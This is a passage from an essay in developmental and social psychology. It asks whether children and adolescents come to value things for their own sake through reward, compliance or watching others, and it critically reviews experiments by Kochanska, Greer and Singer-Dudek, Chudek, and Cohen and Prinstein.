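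### Accepting a standard without enjoying it

Most of these experiments measure interest, but people can hold a standard without finding it interesting or enjoyable. Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory allows for this by distinguishing reasons for following a standard, from outside pressure to full acceptance. The table applies these reasons to a girl who tidies away her toys. In the last row, she tidies because she enjoys it.

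| Name in the theory | Why she tidies | What would make her stop |
|---|---|---|
| External regulation | Her father will take away her tablet if she doesn't | He stops checking |
| Introjection | She would feel ashamed of a messy room | The shame wears off |
| Identification | She thinks tidiness matters because people trip over toys | She learns that nobody trips |
| Integration | Tidying fits her wider wish to be considerate | She stops caring about being considerate, or finds that nobody minds the mess |
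| Intrinsic motivation | She likes sorting toys by colour | She gets bored |

Introjection resembles Byrnes's imagined disapproval, since the girl now puts pressure on herself. With identification and integration, she accepts the reason for the standard, and Deci and Ryan regard her as acting by choice. But they still class the first four types as extrinsic motivation, because she tidies for the results. She may fully accept the standard without coming to enjoy tidying.

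So internalised values don't "become intrinsic" in the psychologists' sense, though they may still be ends. The considerate girl may want her family to be comfortable for its own sake, and tidy as a means to that. But she might instead want to be considerate so that people will like her, and the theory's categories don't distinguish between these two cases.

The experiments on prizes measured interest, so they don't show that a prize for honesty would make a child care less about telling the truth.

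### Tidying up while mother is next door

Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, studied how toddlers obey, looking for the beginnings of internalised standards. In *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001) followed 108 children in Iowa, most of them white, from 14 to 45 months of age. The children's mothers asked them to clear up toys scattered all over the floor and forbade them to touch a shelf of very attractive toys.

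Observers scored each child's behaviour in 30-second intervals. They recorded "committed compliance" when a child who was tidying moved eagerly from one pile of toys to the next, or when a child looked at the shelf, said something like "no touch" and turned away. They recorded "situational compliance" when a child tidied half-heartedly or only after prompting, or stopped touching the toys when told to but soon went back to the shelf. The children found tidying much harder than leaving the shelf alone. When they were 45 months old, observers recorded committed compliance in 85% of the intervals scored for the shelf, but in only 29% of those for tidying.

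Kochanska and colleagues then observed the children without their mothers. When the children were 33 and 45 months old, each mother asked her child to finish tidying and went next door for five minutes. In another test, used at every age, she repeated the ban on the shelf, gave the child a dull sorting job and left for eight minutes. After the first minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the toys and left.

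Children who had obeyed willingly, which is called committed compliance, also tended to behave better alone. Of 24 correlations between committed compliance and behaviour when alone, 12 were statistically significant, all of them positive. Situational compliance had no significant positive correlations and two negative ones. The abstract of Kochanska and Aksan's *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience* reports the same pattern over a longer period, with committed compliance in toddlers predicting how well they had internalised rules by preschool age.

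At 45 months, tidying willingly correlated moderately with tidying when alone (0.44), as did willingly avoiding the shelf with avoiding it when alone (0.38). Squaring these correlations shows that the tidying measures shared about 19% of their variation between children, and the shelf measures about 14%.

Children who tidied willingly were hardly more likely than others to leave the shelf alone willingly. If they had been learning a broad rule such as "do what Mother wants", we would expect children who were willing in one task to be willing in the other. Keeping up a boring job and resisting a tempting toy take different skills, so children could have such a rule and still manage only one of the tasks. But the results give little support to the idea that toddlers quickly generalise from separate acts of obedience to one abstract value.

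It is also unclear how well committed compliance measures whether a child accepts a rule. Researchers counted beaming or clapping after putting toys in the basket towards it, so some of these children may just have enjoyed tidying. When a child leaves an attractive toy alone, the reason can't be enjoyment, but it may be fear. Laurin and Joussemet (2017) point out that researchers on toddlers call self-control "autonomous" when a child manages it without a parent's help or supervision. For Deci and Ryan, the word means something closer to acting by one's own choice. A boy who leaves the toy alone because he is afraid his mother will find out is autonomous only in the first sense.

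Researchers also disagree about how the two kinds of obedience are related. *From compliance to self‐regulation*, based on 1,364 American children, describes a progression from situational to committed compliance and then to self-regulation. If so, grudging obedience may be an early step towards accepting a rule. Kochanska and colleagues think the two kinds have different motives, and the weak results for situational compliance support their view. But in their study, grudging tidying became more common with age while grudging avoidance of the shelf became rarer, so the progression may depend on what parents ask for.

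### Force, explanation and temperament

The psychologist Martin Hoffman thought that how parents correct children affects what the children learn. He contrasted asserting power, through force, threats or taking things away, with explaining to a child how they have hurt someone. A threat draws the child's attention to the punishment, while an explanation draws it to the person they hurt, such as a crying brother, and may lead the child to feel guilty.

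Praising a child for sharing can teach the child to please adults rather than to be generous. Explaining how the child's actions affect others might help. A parent who says "He's crying because you took his lorry" draws the child's attention to a brother's feelings, which matter even when no adult is there. Sharing is then a means to the brother's happiness, which the child may value for its own sake and can find new ways to bring about.

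Children don't always take from a lesson what their parents intended. In 1994 Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued that to adopt a parent's value, a child must understand the parent's message correctly and then accept it. A child who hears "don't take his lorry" may conclude that lorries are forbidden. Another may understand the rule but think it unfair, perhaps because his brother takes lorries all the time. They thought no method of discipline works best with every child, because acceptance depends on whether the child finds the parent's response fair and on the child's relationship with the parent.

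Kochanska and colleagues scored how often mothers used force, meaning threats, rough handling or other firm control. At 45 months, children whose mothers used more force obeyed less willingly (a correlation of −0.42) and behaved worse when alone with the forbidden toys (−0.32). When the researchers analyzed force and both kinds of compliance together, willing compliance still predicted how the child behaved alone, but force did not improve the prediction. Force may still do harm by making children less willing to obey.

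Children's behavior could also affect how their parents discipline them. A mother whose son keeps grabbing toys from the shelf has more reason to be forceful than a mother whose daughter turns away by herself. *From compliance to self‐regulation* reports that children's self-control and their mothers' sensitivity influence each other. In *Toddlers' self-regulated compliance to mothers, caregivers, and fathers*, a study of 90 toddlers, Feldman found that willing obedience was associated with warmth in the adult's discipline, but also with the child's own ability to manage emotions.

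Temperament is a particular problem for the shelf results. Kochanska and colleagues measured fearfulness by showing the children odd masks and taking them into a room full of strange objects. They measured self-control with tasks such as waiting to eat a sweet. Fearful children were more willing to leave the shelf alone when their mothers were there, but no more willing to tidy. Children with more self-control also did better with the shelf (correlations were as high as 0.44). A cautious child might therefore avoid the toys with or without a parent in the room, even without having internalised the rule. The main analysis allowed for the child's sex, the child's interest in the toys and the mother's use of force, but not for fearfulness or self-control. Mothers and children also share genes, so a calm mother can have a calm child without her behaviour being the cause.

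The experiments on rewards avoid these problems because the researchers randomly chose which children got a cube, but they followed the children only briefly. Kochanska and colleagues followed families for over two years but couldn't randomly assign children to mothers. A trial could combine both advantages by teaching a random half of a group of parents to explain harm more often, then observing their children a few years later.

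Such a trial would need a better test than the shelf, because the mother repeats her ban just before she leaves, so the child is following a fresh instruction. If she came back and allowed the toys, even the best-behaved child would presumably play with them. For a rule against hurting people, the same test is whether a child still refuses to hit a smaller boy after an adult says hitting is fine today.

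## Can watching someone pursue a thing make it an end for the observer?

The toddlers who helped for cubes and the children who tidied up for their mothers were all rewarded themselves, even if only with praise. On Rigoli's account of imitative incentive learning, the boy at the skate park could come to want skating for its own sake just by watching the older boy, without being rewarded himself. This is hard to show, because observers also learn many other things that could make them do the same as the person they watch.

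### Inferring an end and adopting it

An observer would have to infer another person's end and then adopt it. Even toddlers can infer what someone is trying to do. In a 1995 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail at several tasks. When their turn came, the children did what he had been trying to do rather than copying his failed attempts.

But working out what someone wants doesn't make a person want it. A detective can discover that a murderer was after an inheritance without starting to covet it, and a dog owner may know exactly how much her dog enjoys rolling in fox droppings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boy decides skating is worth 8 in itself to the older boy. He has learned a fact about the older boy, and skating still scores 0 in his own reward function. A simple formula, which isn't Rigoli's, shows what the second step would have to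 add:

r_new = r_old + β(m − r_old)

Here r is the thing's score in the observer's reward function, m is what the observer thinks it is worth in itself to the other person, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how readily the observer adopts that person's ends. The detective's β is 0, so r doesn't change. If the boy's β is 0.25, his r for skating rises from 0 to 0 + 0.25 × (8 − 0) = 2, although he has never been on a board. Rigoli claims, in effect, that β is sometimes above 0.

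If he is right, mistakes in the first step could create ends that nobody had before. Suppose a girl watches her father put aside every spare coin. He is saving for a house, but she thinks he cares about saving itself, much as Alice's assistant might think Alice loves vegetables. If the girl adopts the end she attributes to him, she will value saving for its own sake, which he never did. A means would become an end more quickly this way than in the way Mill described, since the girl need never have bought anything.

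### Other things an observer can learn

People may copy others automatically or to make friends, and neither requires them to adopt a new end. Rigoli thinks these explanations don't cover some cases, because people sometimes copy a person's goal rather than their movements, and do so when nobody is around to bond with.

An observer can also learn that an action brings rewards. In an experiment that Albert Bandura and colleagues published in 1963, children watched a film of someone attacking a doll. Children who saw the attacker rewarded were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who had seen no film, and children who saw the attacker punished were less aggressive. The simplest explanation, as Rigoli says, is that the children learned what attacking the doll leads to. They already liked rewards and disliked punishments, so only their beliefs had to change.

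Seeing someone else rewarded might also make a neutral thing attractive. Arenson tested this in 1976 with 36 preschool children and a green light. Some children pushed a stylus into a hole, saw the light and got a reward. Others watched children do this, and a third group did neither. Arenson then let each child choose between two holes, one of which turned on the light. The children who had watched chose that hole more often than the third group, and also more often than the children who had been rewarded. The second result is odd if seeing a reward is just a weaker version of getting one. Perhaps the children who had watched were eager to have a turn.

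This is conditioned reinforcement learned by watching. It differs from imitative incentive learning because the observer sees the light together with a reward and doesn't have to infer anyone's goal. The experiment also doesn't show that the light had become an end. Rigoli points out that nobody has made the reward worthless in an experiment of this kind and then tested whether observers still want the signal.

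Rats don't seem to learn very easily by watching others. According to *Observing a trained demonstrator influences associative appetitive learning in rats*, rats that watched a trained rat respond to a light for food did not learn to connect the light with food, even when they could see the food. But watching did affect how they behaved once their own training began.

Fear passes between animals more readily. *Learning via instructions about observations* describes a line of research, beginning with Susan Mineka's work on rhesus monkeys, in which another individual's reaction serves as the reward or shock. A monkey that sees another monkey panic at a snake has an unpleasant experience while looking at the snake. A friend's delight might work the same way. A girl who sees her friend beam at a sticker album may come to like sticker albums because seeing the smile was pleasant, without thinking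 about what her friend wants.

Stories could have a similar effect. Rigoli and Lennon (2025) suggest in *Cultural Incentive Learning* that tales, myths and rumours let people learn from other people's rewards and punishments. They give the example of *Little Red Riding Hood*, which taught French peasants the importance of being shrewd.

An observer can also draw two opposite lessons from one scene. In Rigoli's example, a child sees a classmate punished for giving up on maths exercises. The punishment gives the child a reason to keep working, but the child may also infer that the classmate dislikes maths, and come to like maths less.

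### Attacking a doll and catching a goal

In Bandura and colleagues' earlier experiment, from 1961, children watched an adult attack a doll, and nobody rewarded or punished the adult. When the children later had access to the doll, they were more aggressive towards it than children who had watched no one. Rigoli suggests that the children who saw the attack may have inferred that the adult wanted to damage the doll, and adopted this end.

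A simpler explanation is that the children may have learned that hitting the doll was allowed or looked like fun, neither of which requires them to care about damaging it. Children who wanted to damage the doll for its own sake should have been just as happy to cut it with scissors, while children who found hitting fun should have enjoyed hitting a pillow nearly as much. Hitting the doll as the adult did is consistent with either motive, so it doesn't show which one a child had.

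Researchers who study "goal contagion" ask whether people adopt one another's goals. In 2004, Henk Aarts and colleagues divided participants into those who were generally interested in money and those who weren't. Participants read a short description, either of a person trying to earn money or of something else. Among those interested in money, the ones who had read about the person trying to earn it pursued money more in a later task. The description made no difference to those who weren't interested in money.

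Rigoli concludes that the description reminded people of an end they already had, much as seeing someone eat can remind a person that they are hungry. Imitative incentive learning should have worked on the people who didn't care about money, so the result is evidence against it, but only weak evidence, because reading one short description is very different from growing up around people who care about money. A 2021 meta-analysis by Brohmer and colleagues found the evidence for goal contagion itself inconclusive.

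### Taking on another person's choices

In an experiment by Garvert and colleagues (2015), participants first chose between a smaller amount of money soon and a larger amount later. They then made the same kind of choice for another person, and learned after each one what that person would have preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the other person's.

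A common formula for such choices calculates the present value of a delayed sum by dividing the amount, A, by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. Suppose a participant with a k of 0.05 can have £10 today or £20 in 30 days. The later sum is worth 20 / (1 + 0.05 × 30) = £8 to them now, so they take the £10. The other person has a k of 0.02 and values the later sum at £12.50. If choosing for this person lowers the participant's k to 0.03, the later sum becomes worth about £10.53 to the participant, who will now wait for it.

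So people's preferences can shift towards someone else's, but this doesn't mean they have acquired a new end. The participants wanted money before and after, and only their patience changed. Rigoli also points out that the feedback may have worked as praise. Participants who chose to wait and learned that the other person would have waited too may have felt approved of, and so waited more often. He argues that the observer should do nothing while watching, to rule this out.

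Najar and colleagues (2020) came closer to this. Their participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, each of which paid out money with a certain probability. On some turns they only watched another person choose, and didn't see whether that person won. The choices they saw still influenced their own, in a way that fits the idea that seeing someone pick a symbol makes it more valuable to the observer.

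In the Rescorla-Wagner formula, the other person's choice could take the place of the reward. Suppose a symbol is worth 5 to the participant, seeing someone choose it counts as a reward of 8, and the learning rate is 0.2. The symbol's value rises to 5 + 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 5.6, although the participant hasn't seen it bring any reward. This is an unusually simple version of imitative incentive learning, since the participant doesn't have to work out what the other person wants.

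But everyone knew the symbols paid money. If a woman sees a stranger keep choosing the left-hand symbol, she can reasonably conclude that the stranger has found it pays better. She would then choose it more often too, and the 5.6 would reflect only a better guess about the money. Rigoli accepts that the experiment can't exclude this explanation, and says the same of several similar experiments. A test that could exclude it would need to use something that observers have no reason to connect with money, food or anything else they want.

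### The children and the plastic discs

Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), in *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation*, tested whether small plastic discs, or a piece of string for one child, would encourage six children aged three to five to answer correctly. The discs and string didn't do so on tasks the children could already do or on new ones, although the children did work for food they liked on the familiar tasks.

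Each participant then worked on another task next to a child of similar age. A partition hid the other child's work, but not the discs the other child received. The participant got no discs, however well they did. This went on until the participant repeatedly asked for discs or tried to take them from the other child. When Greer and Singer-Dudek repeated the original tests, the discs and string encouraged correct answers from all six children, on both familiar and new tasks.

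The study had only six children, but the researchers compared each child with their own earlier performance and found the same change in all six. Besides grabbing at discs, the children worked for them on tasks unrelated to the other child.

Rigoli thinks this experiment and others like it are the most compelling evidence so far for imitative incentive learning. He argues that the children had never experienced the discs together with a reward and did nothing while watching that could have been rewarded. He concludes that they can't have wanted the discs as a means, and must have adopted what they took to be the other child's end. Writing with Lennon, he says only that the result is consistent with this interpretation.

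The caution is justified because the children were working beside a child who kept getting discs, while their own work earned none. Rigoli is therefore wrong to say that they were just watching. They almost certainly noticed that they were missing out, and a small child who wants what another child has may simply mind being left out. Researchers have also seen young children compete for a toy when an identical one is available.

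The discs also already had some meaning. In the first tests they had come only after correct answers, and on the new tasks an adult corrected wrong ones. A child could therefore have seen a disc as a sign of a correct answer, like a gold star, without caring about it until another child started collecting them. Or the children may have thought the discs were useful. Many classrooms use tokens that pupils can swap for treats, and a child from such a classroom might well assume that discs handed out by an adult had some use too. More generally, Cigales (1995), in *Vicarious Reinforcement Is a Result of Earlier Learning*, argued that the effect of seeing others rewarded depends on what the observer has already learned.

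The children saw another child receive the discs, but it isn't clear that they saw anyone pursue them. Someone who sees a man being handed a leaflet in the street doesn't learn whether he wanted it. The children may have inferred that their neighbour wanted discs, which is the first step in Rigoli's account, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

### Did the children want discs because they couldn't have any?

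The researchers who continued this work came to call their procedure "conditioning-by-denial", which suggests that being denied the discs matters. *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation* describes a test of whether denial alone is enough. Three preschoolers initially had little interest in strings or toothpicks. The researchers put these items in a cup in front of an empty chair and didn't let the child have any, which had no effect. They then did the same with another child in the chair, and all three preschoolers began to work for strings or toothpicks.

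So denial alone isn't enough, at least for these three children. But the result doesn't show that they adopted the other child's end. If they resented someone else having what they couldn't, the cup would also matter to them only when someone was behind it.

Adults don't seem to have the same effect as children. In an experiment by Singer-Dudek, Chang and Longano, three preschoolers watched an adult receive a neutral item that they were denied, for at least eight sessions. The children didn't come to value the item until another child took the adult's place. Perhaps children adopt ends mainly from other children, or perhaps a four-year-old compares himself with other four-year-olds and doesn't expect to be given whatever an adult gets. In both this experiment and the one with the empty chair, the condition that worked came second, so some of its effect may have built up during the first.

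An adult's approval probably isn't the explanation either. Three four-year-olds came to value metal washers even when no adult was present and a machine dropped the washers into another child's cup. The three still got no washers themselves, though, so going without could explain the change.

Chang, in *Observational Stimulus Control on Establishing Conditioned Reinforcement for Looking at Books*, tried to separate the effect of being denied something from the effect of seeing another child praised. Four children who weren't much interested in books first watched a child read and receive frequent praise, while they got neither books nor attention. Afterwards, three of them learned new words faster, and two spent longer looking at printed words. With six other children, Chang left out the praise and gave another child books for correct answers. All six came to value books and learned new words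 faster. Chang concluded that some earlier effects attributed to seeing others rewarded may be due to going without. That would also explain why Arenson's observers liked the green light even more than the children who had received the rewards.

Being denied something could still lead a child to value it for its own sake. A child who wants a book because the boy beside her has one may open it, enjoy the story and become a lifelong reader, just as Allport's student took up a subject because of the timetable and came to value it for its own sake. There is less to enjoy in a plastic disc. If envy was the only reason the children wanted discs, their interest should fade once they have as many as the other child.

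### How to find out whether the discs became an end

Greer and Singer-Dudek mention no devaluation test in their summary of the experiment, and it isn't obvious what they would have devalued. With rats, an experimenter can spoil the sugar water. The discs had no equivalent reward, only possible ones such as treats, fairness or a feeling of success, and an experimenter would have to remove each in turn.

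Research on fear provides a model for part of this. *Preventing the Development of Observationally Learnt Fears in Children* describes an experiment in which children watched a video of adults who were afraid of an animal. One group then heard a normal heartbeat and was told that it belonged to the adult they had seen, a second group heard a racing heartbeat, and a third heard nothing. The researchers predicted that the normal heartbeat would prevent the fear from developing. The equivalent for discs would be to show the observer that the other child had never cared about them, perhaps by letting her watch that child tip them all into a bin.

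A better experiment would show someone making an effort to get something the child couldn't mistake for a token. Suppose a child watches a girl pull a stiff handle again and again to make a lamp glow blue. Nobody praises or pays her, and a screen hides her face so that the child can't enjoy her smile. The researchers randomly assign each child to one of three versions. In the first, the child has an identical lamp and can switch it on at any time. In the second, the child's lamp is locked. In the third, the child's lamp works, but the girl's lamp comes on by itself, as often as in the other versions, while she ignores it and does something else.

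The next day each child is alone with two new pedals. One lights a blue lamp and the other an equally bright green one, and both get harder to press. The table shows whether each explanation predicts that the child will work harder for blue. The last column is for children who saw the girl pull the handle, had a working lamp of their own, and then had time to learn that nothing else happens when it lights up.

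| Why the child wants the blue lamp | Own lamp works | Own lamp is locked | Girl ignores her lamp | Child finds that the lamp leads to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the girl's end | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minded going without | No | Yes | No | No |
| Thinks the lamp is useful | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Has got used to blue lamps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Children working for the blue lamp in every version except the one in which the girl ignored it would be much better evidence for imitative incentive learning than the discs are. The researchers should also ask each child what the girl was trying to do. If children who thought she wanted the handle itself worked just as hard for the lamp as those who thought she wanted the light, then working out her end probably had little effect on how hard they worked.

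Imagined approval would be harder to rule out. A child pressing the pedal alone might picture the girl being impressed, and the table would look the same. The researchers could tell the child that the girl now thinks blue lamps are babyish, but a child who adopts other people's ends could adopt her new dislike too, which is the same flaw as in spoiling a rat's sugar water. A better test would vary how much the child cares about the girl's opinion. On Byrnes's account, a girl whose opinion means nothing to the child should have little effect. Rigoli's account allows some models to be more influential than others, but it doesn't require the observer to want anything from them.

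### Why do children copy useless steps?

Children often copy actions that plainly achieve nothing, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a well-known experiment published by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten in 2005, a person poked a stick into the top of a puzzle box, which had no effect, and then opened a door in the front to get a prize. When the box was opaque, both young chimpanzees and children of three and four tended to copy the poking. When the box was transparent and they could see that the poking was useless, the chimpanzees mostly went straight for the door, but the children continued to copy it.

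These children copied what the person did even though it had nothing to do with the prize, whereas Meltzoff's toddlers ignored what the adult did and went for what he was after. Copying a useless step may still fit with imitative incentive learning, because an action with no visible purpose is a fairly good candidate for an end. If a woman always taps a box before opening it, and tapping doesn't help her open it, perhaps she likes to tap.

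There are at least three other explanations. Derek Lyons and colleagues argued that children assume an adult's deliberate actions are necessary, so a child who pokes the box has a mistaken belief about how it works. Others think children copy to be like the adult or to get on with them, the social explanation that Rigoli discusses. Or children may take the poking to be the proper way to open the box, as many families sing before cutting a birthday cake. In that case they have learned a norm, and might protest if somebody skipped the poking.

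Testing children with a box they know is empty would help separate these explanations. A child who thinks poking is necessary to get the prize, or is the proper way to get it, would have no reason to poke the box. A child who has come to value poking should still do it. So might a child who is trying to please the adult, but only if the adult is around or the child imagines them. I would guess very few children would poke an empty box for long. Over-imitation is good evidence that children copy faithfully, but not that they come to value the actions they copy for their own sake.

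### Is imitation a separate way of learning?

Rigoli presents imitative incentive learning as distinct from conditioned reinforcement, because the thing that gains value never comes with a reward. Byrnes doesn't think people have a separate learning process for imitation. He agrees that they copy one another a great deal and learn much of their culture that way, but he thinks they do it because they want to and it feels good and right. In his view, the reward that makes copying feel good is the same kind that teaches people everything else.

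The commenter who asked Byrnes about the mathematician's pill disagreed and thought most human learning was imitation. Children pick up their language from parents and playmates, for example. It does seem strange to say that a toddler acquires a Glasgow accent because she wants to. Byrnes could answer that matching the sounds people make is innately rewarding, and that the toddler needn't be aware of wanting it. But if every act of copying comes with a reward that nobody can observe, it's hard to say what evidence would count against his view.

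The two accounts may not differ much about the boy at the skate park. Suppose that as he watches, he enjoys picturing the older boy admiring him, and this makes skating a little more attractive. An experimenter would count this as imitative incentive learning because nobody has rewarded him, while Byrnes would count it as ordinary reward learning, with a reward that came from the boy's own thoughts. If the boy got no such pleasure, he could still come to want to skate by watching on Rigoli's account, but he shouldn't on Byrnes's.

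Another commenter asked Byrnes why people's interests differ if being liked is so rewarding, since friends could all agree to care about the same things. Byrnes imagined two eight-year-olds, Joey and Billy, who meet at break. Joey read a book about trains the night before, and Billy read one about dinosaurs. Each wants to see the other's face light up at a new fact, so each keeps changing the subject. If they had read the same book, neither would have had anything new to tell the other. The differences between friends are also a problem for a very simple theory of copied ends, in which friends who watch each other for long enough should end up wanting the same things. Something must keep their interests different, and a wish to impress is a reasonable candidate.

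Byrnes argues that people don't learn by imitation in the technical sense, mainly by comparing them with language models. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its predictions then become what it writes. If it has learned that a character in a story would lie at this point, it can write the lie without any further step. But a woman married for thirty years can often predict what her husband will say about taxes, and she won't say it herself unless she wants to, or at least has some reason to.

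Inferring someone's end is different from adopting it. For a language model's behaviour, training largely removes this difference, because predicting what a person would write and writing it are the same operation. It is less clear that a model that writes like someone who loves chess therefore values chess. People never adopt most of the ends they recognise in others. Byrnes thinks reward determines which ones they adopt. Rigoli thinks people may also have a tendency to adopt what others pursue, but his best evidence, the disc experiments, can't yet distinguish that tendency from a four-year-old's dislike of being left out.

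## Do people take on the values of those they admire, or only their behaviour?

The boy at the skate park also watches two teachers, a bus driver and an uncle who fishes, but he takes up nothing they care about. Any theory that people adopt others' ends has to explain why they adopt so few. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that people adopt ends mainly from the sort of people they imitate in other ways, such as those who are similar to them, skilled or high in status. In the simple formula for adopted ends, β would then depend on who is being imitated. With a β of 0.25 for the older boy, skating became worth 2 to the younger one. If his β for his uncle is only 0.05, and the uncle values fishing at 8, fishing becomes worth 0.4 to him.

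Status might also have a shallower effect. The boy could talk and dress like the skaters when they are around but not care about any of it at home. Experimenters can partly separate these possibilities by comparing what people do in front of someone they look up to with what they choose in private.

### Admiration and fear

People defer to those they fear as well as to those they admire. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, called the first kind of standing dominance and the second prestige. A dominant person gets his way by force or threats, while others defer freely to a prestigious person, usually because they value what he can do and hope to stay close enough to learn it. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in Humans*, report growing evidence that dominance and prestige are separate in people.

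This deference is useful to newcomers. Someone who has just joined a group of hunters may not be able to tell who hunts well, because daily results depend so much on luck, but can easily see whom the others listen to. Prestige bias is the tendency to learn from people whom others defer to. Henrich and Gil-White think it evolved because it led people to good teachers, and they expected it to extend beyond the skill that earned the prestige. A learner who can't tell which habits make a hunter successful may copy his early nights and his lucky charm as well as his aim. Perhaps the learner could also pick up the hunter's love of hunting this way.

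A boy who fears a gang leader has a reason to do what the leader wants, but only when the leader might find out. So if people take on values from those above them, they probably do so mostly from people they admire rather than fear.

But admiration depends on values. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the evidence since Henrich and Gil-White, points out that a successful footballer may have no prestige among people who don't like football, and that punks may think more of a multicoloured mohawk than of a suit. Admiration therefore can't be the source of all a person's values. The boy must already have cared about something the older boy had, even if it was only attention.

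### Whom do small children copy?

Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, looked for prestige bias in 23 Canadian children of about four. The children watched a video of two women playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders came in, stood between the women and did nothing but watch one of them for ten seconds. In later clips each woman appeared alone and made a choice, for example grimacing at a cup of blue water and drinking from a cup of yellow water. The children then made the same choices themselves.

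The odds that a child would follow a woman were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched her. If the children had no other reason to prefer either woman, this means they followed the watched one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the two women used the same made-up name for different objects, the bystanders' attention made no detectable difference to whom the children believed.

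In a second experiment, with 48 children, the bystanders watched one of the women either while she used things such as crayons or while she ate and drank. Children later copied her about 69% of the time when the test was of the same kind, but only 52% of the time, no better than chance, when it was of the other kind. For example, a child who had seen others watch a woman draw tended to copy how she used a peg board, but not what she drank.

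These children don't seem to have admired the woman much, since they had no particular wish to play with her. When asked whom the bystanders had looked at, only 22 of the 48 picked one of the women, and 12 of those 22 were right. A wish to be like her probably wasn't why the children copied her, and it is hard to see how a conscious wish to please her could have been.

They also had something to find out. In one test, each woman looked into two closed containers, made a disgusted face at the contents of one and reached happily into the other. The child couldn't see inside and had to pick one for a snack. Following a woman whom other people seem to think worth watching is a sensible way to get the nicer snack, and the child wanted a nice snack all along. Only the child's beliefs need have changed. To find out whether the children had come to like different foods, the experimenters would have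 had to let them taste both, preferably several times, and see whether the preference lasted. (Both containers in fact held the same fruit sweet.)

Heyes (2017), in *When does social learning become cultural learning?*, asks researchers who study whom children copy to distinguish more clearly between what such a tendency is good for and how it works. Chudek and colleagues say the mechanism remains largely unknown, though they can rule out that the bystanders' gaze just made one woman more memorable, since children should then have copied her in everything. A mechanism for finding out who knows what needn't affect what anyone values for its own sake.

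Jiménez and Mesoudi call the support for prestige bias "mixed". They describe a later experiment by Chudek and others (2016) in which children aged two to seven watched two women get stickers out of a puzzle box. The children copied useless steps just as readily from the woman whom bystanders ignored as from the one they watched. This result is more relevant because a step with no visible purpose is a better candidate for something valued for its own sake than a choice of snack is. In an experiment by McGuigan (2013), however, five-year-olds copied more useless steps from their head teacher than from a visiting researcher or a stranger. But a head teacher can tell a child off, so the children may have been deferring to authority.

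Adults also use other people's attention as a guide, sometimes even when they have better information. Atkisson and colleagues (2012) had people design virtual arrowheads for a hunting game, and the players tended to copy the designs that others had looked at longest. When the game began to show how well each design scored, players relied about equally on the scores and the looking times, although the two were unrelated. They may have been following a habit from ordinary life or from the earlier rounds. Either way, they presumably wanted a good score throughout and copied to get one.

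### Popular classmates in a staged chat room

Adolescents resemble their friends partly because they choose friends who are already like them. Cohen and Prinstein (2006), in *Peer Contagion of Aggression and Health Risk Behavior Among Adolescent Males*, avoided this selection effect by inventing the peers. They asked 273 students at a suburban American high school whom they liked spending time with and who was popular. They then picked 43 White boys, aged 16 and 17, whose own standing was about average.

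Each boy believed he was in an online chat room with three others from his year, but a computer was simulating all three. Their names didn't appear, but the screen showed some hobbies for each one, along with the first names and initials of their best friends. For about half the boys, chosen at random, these friends were popular students at the school, and for the rest they were unpopular.

The group then considered a series of situations, such as being offered a joint at a concert. The possible answers ranged from smoking it to telling the others that they shouldn't be smoking. On most questions, the three invented classmates gave answers that were much riskier or more aggressive than those boys at the school usually gave. The real boy always answered last, and his answer appeared on the screen for the others to see. Both groups of boys saw the same answers, but the classmates who seemed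 to be giving them differed.

The computer next told the boy that he was logging off for a private session. The other three disappeared from the screen, and he answered the same questions again. The instructions said that nobody in the chat room would see his answers and that he should feel free to change them.

Finally the boy rejoined the group, and one of the other three members revealed some uncool tastes, such as enjoying time with his parents. The group could now vote a member out if everyone else agreed. The other two voted against the boy who liked his parents, which left the real boy with the deciding vote.

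| Measure | With popular classmates | With unpopular classmates |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or aggressive answers, in front of the group | 0.28 | −0.29 |
| Risky or aggressive answers, in private | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| Voted to exclude the boy with uncool tastes | 86% | 52% |

In the first two rows, 0 is roughly the average for all the boys, and the figures are adjusted for each boy's answers to the same questions before the experiment. The gap between the groups was 0.57 in public and 0.51 in private, so most of the effect remained when the boys thought the others couldn't see. Cohen and Prinstein conclude that the boys had internalised the popular boys' standards and weren't just managing their image.

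Cohen and Prinstein also conclude that boys in the other group moved away from the answers of the unpopular classmates, but this is less certain. They standardised the scores, apparently across the boys in the experiment, which puts the average near 0. If one group rises above the average, the other has to fall below it, even if nothing has influenced it. A third group that answered without seeing anyone else's choices would have shown which group had moved.

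The vote is also hard to interpret because the boy with uncool tastes had popular friends in one version and unpopular friends in the other. Some of the boys who spared him in the second version may have done so because they felt sorry for him, not because they cared less about what the other two thought.

The private answers are the most important result for the question of values, and they suggest that the boys were not only performing. The effect shrank so little in private that other explanations seem a little strained. A boy might have repeated his public answers just to be consistent, although the instructions tried to discourage this. He also knew that he might meet the others later.

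It is less clear what changed in the boys whose answers shifted. They were asked what they would do. A boy who has just learned that popular classmates would accept the joint may honestly predict that he would too, to avoid looking timid in front of them. His belief about what popular people do has changed, but he still doesn't value smoking for its own sake. Cohen and Prinstein similarly think the boys shifted because they wanted to be socially acceptable and to have an identity that others, and perhaps the boys themselves, would think well of. If so, a boy can sincerely adopt a standard in private and still want it as a means, like the person who buys Russian novels in order to be well read.

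Boys with a record of aggression or drug use didn't respond detectably more than the others. The experiment therefore doesn't seem to have worked by reminding boys of a taste for trouble they already had, whereas the description of someone earning money does seem to have reminded people of a goal they already cared about. With only 43 boys, though, a difference would have been easy to miss.

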